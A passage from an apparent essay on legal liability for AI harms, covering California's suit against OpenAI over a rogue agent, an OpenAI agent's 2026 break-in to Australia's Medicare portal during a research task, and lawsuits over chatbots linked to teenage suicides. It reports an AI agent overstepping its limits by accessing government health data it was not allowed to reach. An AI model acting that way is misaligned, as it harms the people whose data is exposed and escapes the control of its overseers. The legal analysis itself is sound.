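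A court order to change how OpenAI tests its models might matter more than any money it has to pay. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reported that Bonta wants a judge to make the company change its practices. The judge would then decide how OpenAI must isolate and monitor its agents, which is much like regulation except that it would not bind rival labs. OpenAI complained that the suit seemed to single it out over a problem that every major lab has found. If every major lab has found the problem, that is a reason for a rule that covers them all.

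### The Medicare breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent doing a health research task got into the Australian government's Medicare portal and accessed public and non-public data, according to Health Tech World's *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (2026). OpenAI did not tell the government until September. ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) reported that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the company had taken too long to reveal the breach. The government may have caused some of the later delay, since Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) described emails and texts that revealed delays in Canberra.

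Albanese said an inquiry would examine whether prosecutors could charge OpenAI with a crime, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI's Breach of Australian Health Department Website Prompts Rebuke From Prime Minister* (2026). No charge appears to have followed so far. Under Australia's federal criminal code, prosecutors can sometimes prove a company's guilty state of mind by showing that its corporate culture encouraged or tolerated the offence, an option American law mostly lacks. They would still have to connect OpenAI's culture to this break-in, which the agent committed while doing research and which nobody seems to have ordered.

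The visible consequences have been political. White's *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to members of Australia's parliament in October and described new measures against rogue agents. The government could not sue or investigate for about three months because it did not know what had happened. This makes the breach a clear case of Shavell's third problem, and a duty to report incidents promptly would have helped the courts as well as the victim.

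### Lawsuits over chatbot harm

Families who say chatbots harmed their relatives have had more success. Megan Garcia sued Google and Character.AI, which offers chatbots with invented personalities, after her 14-year-old son killed himself. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss most of her claims and let her argue that the app was a defective product. The companies agreed in January 2026 to settle her case and four related ones from Florida, Texas, Colorado and New York. Settlements can compensate families, but they don't establish how much care the law requires of other companies.

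OpenAI faces many similar suits. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself, sued the company in August 2025, and seven more suits followed on one day that November. The Raine complaint alleges that OpenAI squeezed months of safety evaluation into a week to launch its GPT-4o model a day before a Google announcement, and that Sam Altman personally overruled staff who wanted more time. It names Altman as a defendant because an officer who personally takes part in a civil wrong can be liable for it. OpenAI answered that it had tested the model thoroughly, including for its effects on users' mental health.

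Governments have also sued. Farrell (2026), in *Open AI hit with lawsuit in California over Hugging Face rogue agent*, reported that OpenAI faced suits in eight states over harm to users, including dangerous medical advice. British Columbia sued it over a school shooting, alleging that the company had failed to report the attacker's violent activity on ChatGPT. In September Florida's attorney general asked a court to temporarily stop OpenAI from developing its technology further. Judges rarely grant such sweeping orders before a trial, but the request shows that a state thinks existing law might allow one.

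The lawsuits probably made chatbots safer for children. OpenAI introduced parental controls about five weeks after the Raine suit, and Character.AI stopped letting under-18s hold open-ended conversations with its chatbots in November 2025. Other pressures were growing at the same time, including a federal inquiry and a new Californian law on companion chatbots, so the suits do not fully explain the changes. Ramakrishnan also cites research suggesting that bad publicity from a lawsuit can deter companies more than the damages do.

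These cases suit the courts unusually well. The family knows who died, the chat logs record what the model told that person, the law recognises the injury, and the company can afford to pay. A customer robbed by an AI agent may have only the last of these advantages, and the victims of a $1 trillion disaster would not even have a defendant able to pay.
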